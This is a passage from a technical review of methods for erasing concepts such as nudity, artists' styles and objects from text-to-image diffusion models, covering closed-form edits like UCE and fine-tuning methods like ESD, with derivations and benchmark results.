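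Automatic tests most easily miss failures in which the image becomes incoherent. On one set of adversarial nudity prompts, Kil and colleagues found that 11.4% of the images from SLD's Max setting no longer showed what the prompt was about, often without a recognisable person, compared with 3.8% for the unprotected model. A nudity detector doesn't flag these images, so they count as successes.

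## Editing the attention weights in one step: Unified Concept Editing

Unlike guidance, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), developed by Gandikota and colleagues, changes the model's weights, and it does this without training. It computes new versions of $W_k$ and $W_v$, the cross-attention matrices that produce each word's key and value. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that these matrices make up 2.23% of the denoising network's weights. In their tests on the same graphics card, a UCE edit took 1.2 seconds, while the fine-tuning method ESD took 62 minutes.

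### The objective and its solution

The developer starts by writing two lists. The edit set $E$ holds the concepts to change, and the preserve set $P$ holds concepts that should stay the same. Each concept enters the computation as its embedding $c$. For every concept in the edit set, the developer also chooses a target output $v^*$, which is what the matrix should produce for that concept from now on. The new matrix $W$ is the one that makes the following sum as small as possible:

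$$\sum_{i \in E} \left\| W c_i - v_i^* \right\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \left\| W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \right\|^2 + \lambda \left\| W - W^{\text{old}} \right\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the edited concepts are from their targets, and the second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved. The third term, the regulariser, penalises any change to the weight matrix, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The regulariser also makes it possible to invert the matrix that appears in the solution. Without it, the embeddings in the sum would have to span the whole embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a short list of concepts can't do that. Gandikota and colleagues add one preserve term for each coordinate direction, which amounts to the third term.

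The sum is quadratic in $W$, so its minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

$$W N = \sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^T + W^{\text{old}} \Big( \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T + \lambda I \Big), \qquad N = \sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T + \lambda I$$

Multiplying both sides by $N^{-1}$ gives the new matrix. If we also subtract the old one, we get the change itself:

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \sum_{i \in E} \left( v_i^* - W^{\text{old}} c_i \right) c_i^T N^{-1}$$

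With a single edited concept $c$, the bracket is the change in output that the developer wants for $c$. The edit gives any embedding $x$ the same change multiplied by $c^T N^{-1} x$. Ideally, this factor is close to 1 for the edited concept and close to 0 for everything else.

### Erasing, moderating and debiasing

Several tasks use the same formula with different target outputs. To erase an artist's style, the developer sets $v^* = W^{\text{old}} c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of an anchor such as "art". The name "Kelly McKernan" then produces roughly the same keys and values as "art". To moderate nudity, Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt as the anchor, so that the word "nudity" no longer specifies any particular content.

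To debias a profession, the developer keeps its embedding and adds some amount of each attribute:

$$v^* = W^{\text{old}} \left( c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p \right)$$

For "doctor", the attributes $a$ could be "male" and "female". Nobody knows the right $\alpha$ values in advance, so the program generates test images, classifies them with CLIP, adjusts each $\alpha$ in proportion to the remaining imbalance, and edits again. When a profession comes within 5% of the desired ratio, the program moves it to the preserve set so that later edits don't disturb it. The published pseudo-code subtracts the desired share from the current one, which would strengthen the bias if the step size is positive, so an implementation should subtract the current share from the desired one.

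Across 35 professions, the average deviation from an equal gender ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 is perfect balance and 1 means everyone depicted has the same gender. Some professions became less balanced, such as counsellors, whose deviation rose from 0.06 to 0.40.

### The earlier methods TIME and MEMIT

UCE combines two earlier editing methods. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, which changes a model's defaults for details the prompt leaves unspecified. For example, after TIME maps "a pack of roses" to "a pack of blue roses", the model draws roses blue by default. TIME's objective has the first and third terms of UCE's but no preserve set.

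Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, each with related prompts that should change and nearby prompts that should not. If an edit turns "a dog" into "a green dog", a puppy should also be green but a cat should not. The new attribute appeared in 88% of images for the edited prompts and 69% for the related ones, but the share of correct images for the nearby prompts fell from 90% to 68%. FID did not reflect this drop and even improved, from 12.67 to 12.10.

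Simultaneous edits also interfered with each other. When Orgad and colleagues edited the model to generate more women for "software developer", it also generated more women for "CEO". Editing one profession at a time reduced their measure of gender bias from 0.57 to 0.28, while editing all of them together reduced it only to 0.48.

The other predecessor, MEMIT, comes from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) and inserts thousands of facts into a language model at once. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) writes MEMIT's objective as one sum over the new facts and another over a random sample of existing associations, the same form as UCE's first two terms. MEMIT uses statistics from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text to represent what the model should keep, while UCE uses a list chosen by the developer. MEMIT also spreads each change over several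 layers, whereas UCE solves for each matrix separately.

UCE's formula reduces to TIME's when the preserve set is empty, and to MEMIT's update when the preserve set is a broad sample of the model's vocabulary. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) points out that MEMIT's derivation assumes the old weights fit the old associations as well as possible. UCE does not need this assumption because it defines the outputs to preserve as those the old matrix produces.

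### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that $W^{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so every original output equals its embedding. Let "Mickey Mouse" be (1, 0), with the target output (0, 1) and $\lambda$ = 0.1. Let a neighbouring concept, "Minnie Mouse", be (0.8, 0.6). We also track the embedding (0, 1), which is at right angles to Mickey Mouse and therefore unrelated to it in the formula. Because the old matrix is the identity, (0, 1) is also the embedding of the anchor, "mouse".

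| Preserve set | New output for Mickey Mouse | Minnie Mouse moves by | "Mouse" moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (0.09, 0.91) | 1.03 | 0 |
| Minnie Mouse | (0.19, 0.81) | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| Minnie Mouse and "mouse" | (0.37, 0.63) | 0.54 | 0.29 |

With an empty preserve set, $N$ has 1.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so $c^T N^{-1}$ is (0.909, 0). The desired change is (−1, 1). Minnie Mouse receives 0.8 × 0.909 = 0.727 of it, which moves her by 1.03, more than her original distance of 0.63 from Mickey Mouse. The embedding (0, 1) receives none of it.

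Adding Minnie Mouse to the preserve set changes $c^T N^{-1}$ to (0.807, −0.842). Minnie Mouse then moves by only 0.20, because the two parts nearly cancel. But "mouse" moves by −0.842 times the change and ends up at (0.84, 0.16), close to where Mickey Mouse used to be, so a request for a plain mouse would produce something like the erased character. Preserving both reduces the side effects, but Mickey Mouse moves only 63% of the way to the target.

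This happens because the example has only two dimensions. A matrix that changes its output for (1, 0) but keeps its output for (0.8, 0.6) must also change its output for (0, 1). With a third dimension, Minnie Mouse could be at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "mouse" at (0, 1, 0). The compensating change would then fall on (0, 0, 1), and the output for "mouse" would stay the same. Real embeddings have many more directions in which the compensating change can do little harm, but fewer of these remain as the edit list grows.

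### Results for artists, objects and nudity

Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists whose styles Stable Diffusion can imitate, erased some, and put the rest in the preserve set. The table shows the effect on images generated from ordinary COCO captions. LPIPS measures the visual difference between two images, here those the original and edited models generate from the same prompt and starting noise.

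| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The FID barely changes up to 100 artists, but the LPIPS rises steadily, so individual pictures change well before the overall statistics do. The model collapses somewhere between 100 and 500 erasures. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. The experiment can't confirm this, because the preserve set shrinks as the edit set grows. The formula suggests a simpler cause, which is that a matrix that must produce the same output for hundreds of different names as for "art" has little capacity left for distinguishing other words.

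For artists who were neither erased nor explicitly preserved, image quality drops after fewer erasures than it does for COCO captions. Images in these artists' styles changed little with up to 50 erasures and got worse beyond 100. Even when Gandikota and colleagues erased only ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep the remaining artists' styles nearly unchanged.

Objects were easier to erase. For ten ImageNet classes, including church, golf ball and French horn, Gandikota and colleagues erased one class at a time with no preserve set and checked the images with a standard classifier. The classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%. Accuracy on the other nine classes did not fall, while ESD reduced it from 78.2% to 63.2%. The garbage truck was the hardest to erase and was still recognised in 14.8% of images. Erasing all ten classes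 together left an accuracy of 4.0% and a CLIP score of 31.02.

UCE was least successful with nudity. On the I2P prompts it reduced nude images by 49%, compared with 64% for the stronger version of ESD. But it changed ordinary images less, with a CLIP score of 31.26 against ESD's 30.45. Gong and colleagues counted exposed body parts instead of images and found 646 with the original model, 354 with Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium setting and 186 with UCE.

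Given the prompt "nudity", the edited model draws landscapes or other unrelated pictures. But many I2P prompts lead to nudity without using the word, and the edit affects them only to the extent that their embeddings resemble that of "nudity".

### RECE: searching for what the edit missed

Gong and colleagues developed Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE) to find and remove such leftovers. If $c$ is the embedding of "nudity", they look for another embedding $c'$ that produces in the edited matrices what $c$ produced in the original ones. This is also a least-squares problem with a direct solution:

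$$c' = \Big( \lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T} W_i^{\text{new}} \Big)^{-1} \Big( \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T} W_i^{\text{old}} \Big)\, c$$

The sums run over all the key and value matrices, and $\lambda$ here keeps $c'$ short. In the two-dimensional example, with an empty preserve set and without this regulariser, the solution is $c'$ = (11, −10), which the edited matrix maps to exactly (1, 0), the old output for Mickey Mouse. The character is therefore still in the model, at an embedding that his name no longer produces. In the real model, a single $c'$ has to fit all the matrices, so the match is approximate, but it was close enough to make the edited model draw nude figures again.

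RECE then works in rounds:

1. The program applies UCE to the original concept.
2. It computes $c'$ from the edited matrices.
3. It applies UCE again, this time mapping $c'$ to the anchor.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, three times for nudity and once for an artist's style.

The regulariser in step 2 protects the rest of the model by keeping $c'$ short, since a longer $c'$ leads to a larger edit and a $c'$ of zero would change nothing. Without the regulariser, Gong and colleagues found that images of unrelated concepts got significantly worse. Further rounds of erasure also damage other concepts. After three of them, the derived embedding no longer produced nudity, so erasing it again would only have added to that damage.

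RECE reduced the number of exposed body parts from UCE's 186 to 66, in 3.4 seconds. The FID, measured here against the original model's images, rose from 1.82 to 2.82, and the CLIP score fell from 31.26 to 30.95. On one set of adversarial prompts written without access to the model, RECE cut the attack success rate from 33% to 13%. The extra rounds helped much less against two attacks that use the model's weights, where the rate fell only from about 80% to 65%.

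### SPACE: sparse weights for larger models

The one-step edit works less well on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor of version 1.5. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) used UCE to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, but CLIP still recognised his style in 86% of the images, down from 100%. Increasing the weight of the erasure term damaged the images without removing the style.

Novello and Tonello attribute the problem to the number of key and value weights. SDXL has 340 million, compared with 19 million in version 1.5, and UCE spreads tiny changes over all of them. This explanation is incomplete, because the formula brings a listed embedding equally close to its target whatever the size of the matrix. Another likely reason is that SDXL also feeds a summary of the prompt into the network outside the cross-attention layers, and UCE edits only those layers.

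Their method, SPACE, adds the sum of the absolute values of all the weights to UCE's objective. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. It also rules out a one-step solution, so the program repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It first moves the matrix a small step towards UCE's solution and then brings every weight closer to zero by a fixed amount $\alpha$:

$$w \leftarrow \text{sign}(w) \cdot \max(|w| - \alpha,\ 0)$$

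With $\alpha$ = 0.01, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.29 and a weight of 0.005 becomes 0. The computation takes less than two minutes and sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to zero. The edited weights then need 188 MB of storage instead of 630 MB.

SPACE reduced recognition of Van Gogh on SDXL to 72%, but it also reduced recognition of two artists it was not meant to erase. Recognition of Picasso fell from 100% to 58%, and that of Warhol from 98% to 74%, while UCE left these at 98% and 96%. Novello and Tonello still describe SPACE's result as the best balance between erasing and preserving. SPACE penalises the weights rather than how much they change, so it also weakens weights that only affect other concepts. Some of its extra erasure of Van Gogh may therefore be general damage to artistic styles.

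The results for nudity are better. On 142 I2P prompts, the number of SDXL images with nudity fell from 61 to 37 with UCE, 23 with RECE and 16 with SPACE. On version 1.5, RECE left nudity in 17.6% of images and SPACE in 21.1%, which fell to 2.8% with a stronger penalty. The SDXL comparison is imperfect because SPACE replaced "nude woman" with "woman with clothes", while UCE used only the word "nudity". Novello and Tonello report that UCE did worse with the longer phrases.

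### Double projections: holding the preserve set fixed

UCE treats preservation as one goal among several, so a preserved concept can still move. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, work out by how much. When there is one edited concept $c$, the movement of a preserved concept $p$ relative to that of $c$ is:

$$\frac{\left| c^T N^{-1} p \right|}{c^T N^{-1} c}$$

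In the two-dimensional example, this ratio is 0.80 for Minnie Mouse with an empty preserve set and 0.17 once she is on the list. It does not reach zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore turn preservation into a strict condition. They allow only changes that have no effect on any embedding in the preserve set, and find the best one among these:

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \frac{W^{\text{old}} (c_* - c)\, (Qc)^T}{\|Qc\|^2}$$

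$Q$ is a projection that removes every component in the span of the preserved embeddings, so $Qc$ is the part of the target concept that the preserved concepts don't share. A second, optional projection chooses the anchor. The developer gives several safe concepts instead of a single word, and the program uses the mixture of them closest to the target.

With Minnie Mouse preserved, this formula sends Mickey Mouse exactly to (0, 1) and leaves Minnie Mouse unchanged. But "mouse" now moves by 1.89, even more than with UCE, because the formula protects only the preserved concepts and mixtures of them. Dividing by $\|Qc\|^2$ also makes the edit larger when the target has more in common with the preserved concepts. If the preserve set spans all 768 dimensions, no edit is possible. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues keep only the strongest directions of the preserved space, which weakens the guarantee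 slightly.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they tested the same ten objects as Gandikota and colleagues but counted near-identical classes, such as cassette player and tape player, as one.

| Model and method | Erased object still recognised | Accuracy lost on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
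| FLUX, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| FLUX, double projections | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

UCE did worse here than in its developers' own tests, largely because of two objects. The golf ball was still recognisable in 56% of images and the cassette player in 12%. The official UCE code edits only the last token of a phrase, so with "sphere" as the anchor for "golf ball", the model in effect received "golf sphere" and kept drawing golf balls. Editing every token reduced recognition from 12% to 2%. The appendix attributes this improvement to the golf ball, but the starting figures are the cassette player's. The same problem affects "Mickey Mouse", because editing the last token leaves "Mickey" unchanged.

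Version 1.4 lost 2.4 points on the preserved objects, even though the strict condition should have prevented any loss. The condition holds for the embedding of "church" on its own, but in a full prompt the text encoder produces a slightly different vector for the word, depending on its position and the words around it. UCE has the same problem.

On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided it by editing the text encoder's embedding layer instead of the attention layers. The embedding layer gives each token its starting vector, before the encoder takes position and context into account. The low losses on FLUX therefore don't show that editing its attention layers would work equally well. This edit changes what particular words mean, so a description that avoids those words would probably get past it. The edit is also easy to undo when the weights are public, because FLUX.1 uses ready-made text encoders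 and anyone can download the originals.

Neither paper tests double projections on SDXL. SPEED, which also restricts edits to protect preserved concepts, did poorly on that model in Novello and Tonello's tests, leaving Van Gogh recognisable in 92% of images and nudity in 51 of the 61. Protecting preserved concepts more strictly does not by itself make erasure work on a larger model.

Kim and Qi also count MACE among the closed-form methods, although it relies on adapters, small trainable additions to the network.

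### Choosing the lists and checking the result

A good anchor, such as "mouse" for Mickey Mouse, fits into the same sentences as the target but lacks the feature to be erased. The model must also be able to draw the anchor well. Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the success of an edit and how well the unedited model drew the destination prompt. Several anchors can work better than one. When Zhang and colleagues erased "church" from FLUX with only "factory" as the anchor, 12% of the images still showed a church, compared with 3% when they used both "tower" and "factory". The empty prompt is a reasonable choice when no harmless counterpart exists, but it gives the model nothing to draw in the target's place.

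The edit set should contain all tokens of a name and the main ways of referring to the concept, because a single word can cover only part of it. In 60 images that Gong and colleagues generated from the prompt "nudity", a detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one male body part. UCE's edit of that word reduced female nudity on I2P by 82% but male nudity by only 52%. Adding male nudity to the edit set separately would probably help.

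The preserve set should begin with the closest neighbours and the anchor itself, which can move a long way, as the two-dimensional example shows. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which erasing a concept mainly affected a small group of related ones, so a short list may be enough for objects. Artists seem to need a much longer list, given the 500 that Gandikota and colleagues had to preserve. A larger regularisation weight $\lambda$ also protects everything a little but weakens the erasure. In the example with an empty preserve set, Mickey Mouse moves 91% of the way to the target at $\lambda$ = 0.1 and only half the way at $\lambda$ = 1.

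About 50 artists is a cautious limit for erasure from Stable Diffusion 1.4. To add a name later, a developer should recompute the edit from the original weights with the complete list. A second edit on top of the first can partly undo it, unless the developer moves the erased concepts to the preserve set, as the debiasing procedure does.

To check an edit, the developer can generate images from the same starting noise with the original and edited models and compare them, as with guidance. The prompts should cover the target in several wordings, its neighbours, the anchor and some ordinary scenes. If the target still appears, but only for longer phrases, the edit probably missed a token. If the anchor starts to resemble the target, it belongs in the preserve set. If the composition of ordinary scenes changes while the FID stays the same, the edit list is getting too long.

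## Fine-tuning the model to forget a concept

Fine-tuning takes longer than UCE's one-step edit, but a developer can apply it to any layer, including those for which no formula gives the right weights. Most erasure methods of this kind minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}(\theta)$$

The erasure loss falls as the model's predictions for the target concept approach something harmless. The preservation loss rises when the model's predictions for other prompts change, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. Four methods from 2023 and 2024, all built for Stable Diffusion, introduced most of the versions of these losses that researchers still use.

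### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in March 2023. It needs the name of the concept and no images. The aim is to make a picture $x$ less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^\eta}$$

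Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. In terms of noise predictions, the new model should learn the following:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta \left( \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) \right)$$

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, except that training builds it into the weights. Each of the 1,000 training steps works like this:

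1. The model in training draws a partly denoised picture from the target's name.
2. The frozen original predicts the noise in it twice, with the name and without a prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the training target above.
4. Training moves the new model's prediction for the name towards that target.

Suppose that, for one latent value, the original model predicts 0.10 without a prompt and 0.30 for "Van Gogh". With $\eta$ = 1, the fine-tuned model learns to predict −0.10 for "Van Gogh". If its no-prompt prediction stays at 0.10, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.20) = −1.40, compared with 1.60 for the original model. Guidance therefore shifts the value by 1.50 in both models, but in the fine-tuned model the shift is away from Van Gogh's style.

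ESD's loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the erased concept. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for often replacing the target with something completely unrelated. ESD also has no preservation loss, so it relies on a low learning rate (0.00001), a short training run and a careful choice of layers to protect the rest of what the model can draw.

ESD has two variants, ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains all the others. Gandikota and colleagues found that cross-attention contributes to the shape of a car when the prompt contains the word "car", while self-attention, through which parts of the picture influence each other, contributes to the shape whether or not the word is there. They therefore recommend ESD-x for artists' names and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears without being requested. When they erased Van Gogh's style with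 ESD-u, pictures in other painters' styles also lost some features shared with his.

### Concept ablation

In the same month, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) proposed training the model to draw an anchor concept in place of the one being erased, in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the anchor is "cat".

ChatGPT first writes 200 prompts about cats, from which the original model generates 1,000 pictures. The program then replaces "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts, adds noise to the pictures and minimises this difference:

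$$\left\| \text{sg}\!\left[ \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}}) \right] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{target}}) \right\|$$

Here, sg (stop gradient) means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed and changes only the target's. In the example above, if the model predicts 0.25 for the anchor, the target's prediction moves from 0.30 to 0.25, and guidance gives 1.225. The model then produces an ordinary picture of the anchor, without ESD's large shift in the opposite direction.

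In theory, the prediction for the anchor concept should come from a frozen copy of the original model. Kumari and colleagues take it from the model being trained, which saves memory but works only if that prediction doesn't change during training. To keep it stable, they add a preservation loss, which is ordinary training on pictures of the anchor. Without this loss, making the model forget "Grumpy Cat" could also change its pictures of ordinary cats, because the name contains the word "cat".

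They also tried two alternatives. One pairs the prompt "Grumpy Cat" with pictures of random cats and trains the model to predict the noise added to them. The model learned more slowly this way and did worse on characters such as Nemo and R2D2, probably because a single random sample of noise is a less steady training target than a prediction that averages over many. The other maximises the model's error on pictures of the concept to be forgotten, and it damaged similar concepts.

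Ablation takes about five minutes per concept. It can also remove a single memorised training picture, although finding an anchor is harder in that case because ChatGPT's paraphrases of the original caption often reproduced the picture. The researchers added the three paraphrases that reproduced it most often to the target prompts and used the ten that reproduced it least often as anchors.

Kumari and colleagues report that erasing a concept has little effect on nearby concepts, such as other cat breeds, but *All but One* reports that the erasure does affect nearby concepts.

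### Selective Amnesia

*Selective Amnesia* (2023), from May of that year, borrows its preservation loss from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Elastic weight consolidation, a technique from that field, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for what the model should remember:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2} \left( \theta_i - \theta_i^* \right)^2$$

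$F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, which measures how sensitive the probability of the remembered data is to changes in that weight. With $\lambda$ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 if its Fisher information is 100, and 0.005 if it is 1. Fine-tuning therefore mainly changes weights that have little effect on other concepts. The method also uses generative replay, in which the original model generates images of the concepts to remember and the new model trains on them, so the developer doesn't need the original training data.

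The Fisher information takes a lot of computation and memory. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ entries for the roughly 850 million weights in Stable Diffusion's denoising network. Kumari and colleagues judged methods that need the Fisher information to be infeasible for the largest models. The sum above uses only the diagonal, which has one number per weight, but the program still has to estimate and store these numbers before erasure starts. The diagonal also misses pairs of weights that matter only in combination.

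*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that when the latent is very noisy, a diffusion model's Fisher matrix is close to rank one, so a single vector can represent nearly all of it. The resulting penalty takes no more compute than the diagonal one and may improve on it, but the paper tests it on learning new images in sequence, not on erasure.

### MACE

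*MACE* (2024), short for mass concept erasure, is designed to erase long lists of concepts. Training one set of weights on all of them creates conflicts, so MACE trains a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each concept. A LoRA leaves the matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million. According to the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), MACE also guides the training with cross-attention maps, which show where the concept appears in the picture.

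Adding up a hundred adapters would bring the conflicts back, and averaging them would leave each with a hundredth of its effect. MACE instead computes one merged matrix:

$$\min_{W} \sum_i \left\| W c_i - (W^{\text{old}} + \Delta W_i)\, c_i \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \left\| W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \right\|^2$$

$\Delta W_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes, $c_i$ runs over the embeddings of the erased concepts, and $c_j$ runs over those of generic concepts to keep. This objective has the same form as UCE's, so it has the same kind of direct solution, but a trained adapter supplies the desired output for each erased concept, whereas UCE takes it from the anchor's embedding. *Mosaic* (2026) applies MACE's merging rule to a newer transformer model.

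### The choices, and what goes wrong with each

Researchers disagree about which layers to train. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) warns that ESD-u can badly degrade the remaining concepts and uses ESD-x instead. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that erasing nudity requires ESD-u. It trains only the cross-attention layers, as ESD-x does, but towards the no-prompt prediction, and gets far less nudity than with ESD-x. The paper suggests that negative guidance may be the real weakness. If so, a developer should change the training target before training more layers.

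Training only the text embeddings is a poor way to erase a concept. In Kumari and colleagues' tests, a small misspelling in the prompt brought the erased character back, but not in models whose cross-attention had been retrained.

Training length varies widely. ESD's developers used 1,000 steps. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which erases concepts one after another, trains ESD-x for 200 steps per concept and concept ablation for 100, both at ten times ESD's original learning rate. Too little training leaves the target recognisable, while too much damages the model's other output. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) used ESD to stop models from writing offensive words inside pictures, and found that high learning rates left them unable to write anything meaningful. A developer should save the model at intervals, test each version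 on the target and related concepts, and keep the earliest one that no longer produces the target.

The anchor should be a broader category than the target or a closely related concept. It also influences what users see when they prompt for the erased concept. If "doctor" replaces a named doctor and the model draws nearly all doctors as men, prompts for the named doctor will show the same bias.

The developer must also decide which concepts to protect. *CRCE* (2025) argues that ESD ignores how other concepts relate to the target, some of which should be erased with it while others should stay. Concept ablation explicitly protects the anchor but not the concepts close to it. Selective Amnesia protects only the concepts that appear in the replayed pictures.

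### EraseFlow: training on whole denoising paths

ESD picks its training steps uniformly from the denoising process. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ignores that early steps are much more uncertain than late ones, and that it harms both the erasure and the rest of the model. EraseFlow trains on complete paths from noise to image.

The program draws a picture from a safe anchor prompt such as "fully dressed person" and records every intermediate latent. It then trains the model to follow the same path when the prompt is "nudity", by minimising:

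$$\left( \log Z + \sum_t \log p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c_{\text{target}}) - \log \beta - \sum_t \log q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \right)^2$$

- $p_\theta$ is the probability of each denoising step under the target prompt.
- $q$ is the probability of the matching step in the opposite direction, from picture to noise.
- $\beta$ is a constant reward for every path that comes from the anchor.
- $Z$ is a number that the program learns along the way.

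The formula comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce outcomes in proportion to a reward. A classifier would normally supply that reward, but few concepts have a reliable one. Using the constant instead works about as well. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity remained in 2.8% of I2P images with the constant and 2.1% with a classifier's reward, and the constant did better on two sets of adversarial prompts.

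Kusumba and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero, the target prompt produces the same distribution of images as the anchor. In real training the loss only approaches zero, and the proof covers the prompt used in training, not other ways of asking for the same thing.

### Why rectified-flow transformers need different methods

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 changed both what the network predicts and how it reads the prompt. A rectified-flow model trains on straight lines between noise $z_0$ and a picture $z_1$, and predicts the velocity along the line:

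$$z_t = (1-t)\, z_0 + t\, z_1, \qquad v = z_1 - z_0$$

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* overstates the problem when it describes ESD as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replace the noise predictions in ESD's formula with velocities and can still run the training.

Attention in FLUX is a bigger obstacle. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same fixed embedding of "nude". FLUX puts the text tokens and image patches into one sequence, where each can influence all the others. A word's representation therefore changes from layer to layer as it absorbs information from the image, and FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, which ESD-x, UCE and MACE were designed to edit.

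A third difference is the text encoder. FLUX relies on T5, a language model that represents whole sentences better than single words. When Fan and colleagues looked for the words closest to "nude" in T5's embedding space, they got "lean", "deer" and "girl", so methods that find related concepts by comparing embeddings can't work with T5.

The older methods still have some effect on FLUX.1-dev, as Fan and colleagues' results on the I2P prompts show:

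| Method | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 28.07 |
| Concept ablation | 344 | 22.66 | 29.05 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |

ESD-x removes only a sixth of the nudity. UCE removes the most, but its images are clearly worse and match their captions less well.

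### EraseAnything++

Fan and colleagues train a LoRA on the matrices that produce the text tokens' queries and keys. Their erasure loss combines ESD's target, in its velocity form, with a penalty on attention to the target word. They shuffle the prompt's words during training so that the model can't simply learn to ignore one position.

The preservation loss keeps the velocities for harmless prompts at their original values. Another term is meant to make the attention pattern of "nude" resemble those of three unrelated concepts chosen by GPT-4o and differ from that of its synonym "naked". Minimising this term as printed would do the opposite, so the formula presumably has its numerator and denominator swapped.

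The main innovation is the way the method balances the two losses. Let $g_e$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. The program updates the weights along $d$:

$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left( 0,\ \frac{-g_p \cdot g_e - \varepsilon}{\|g_p\|^2} \right)$$

If erasure doesn't hurt preservation by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ is zero and the update follows the erasure gradient alone. Otherwise, the program adds just enough of the preservation gradient to reduce the harm to $\varepsilon$. With $g_e$ = (1, −1), $g_p$ = (0, 1) and a tolerance of 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the update becomes (1, −0.2). The preservation loss then rises a fifth as fast as it would have, while the first component of the update, which doesn't affect preservation, stays the same. In practice, the program estimates $\lambda$ from the latest change in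 the preservation loss, which avoids computing two gradients.

EraseAnything++ removes less nudity than the best guidance method, Differential Vector Erasure, which left 146 exposed body parts in images from the same model at almost the same FID. But fine-tuning doesn't triple the generation time, and users can't undo it by deleting code.

The paper also reports that EraseAnything++ has the lowest success rates for adversarial prompts on all four benchmarks, but in its table the method has the lowest rate on only one. ESD-x does better on two of the others.

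### Erasure as a reward

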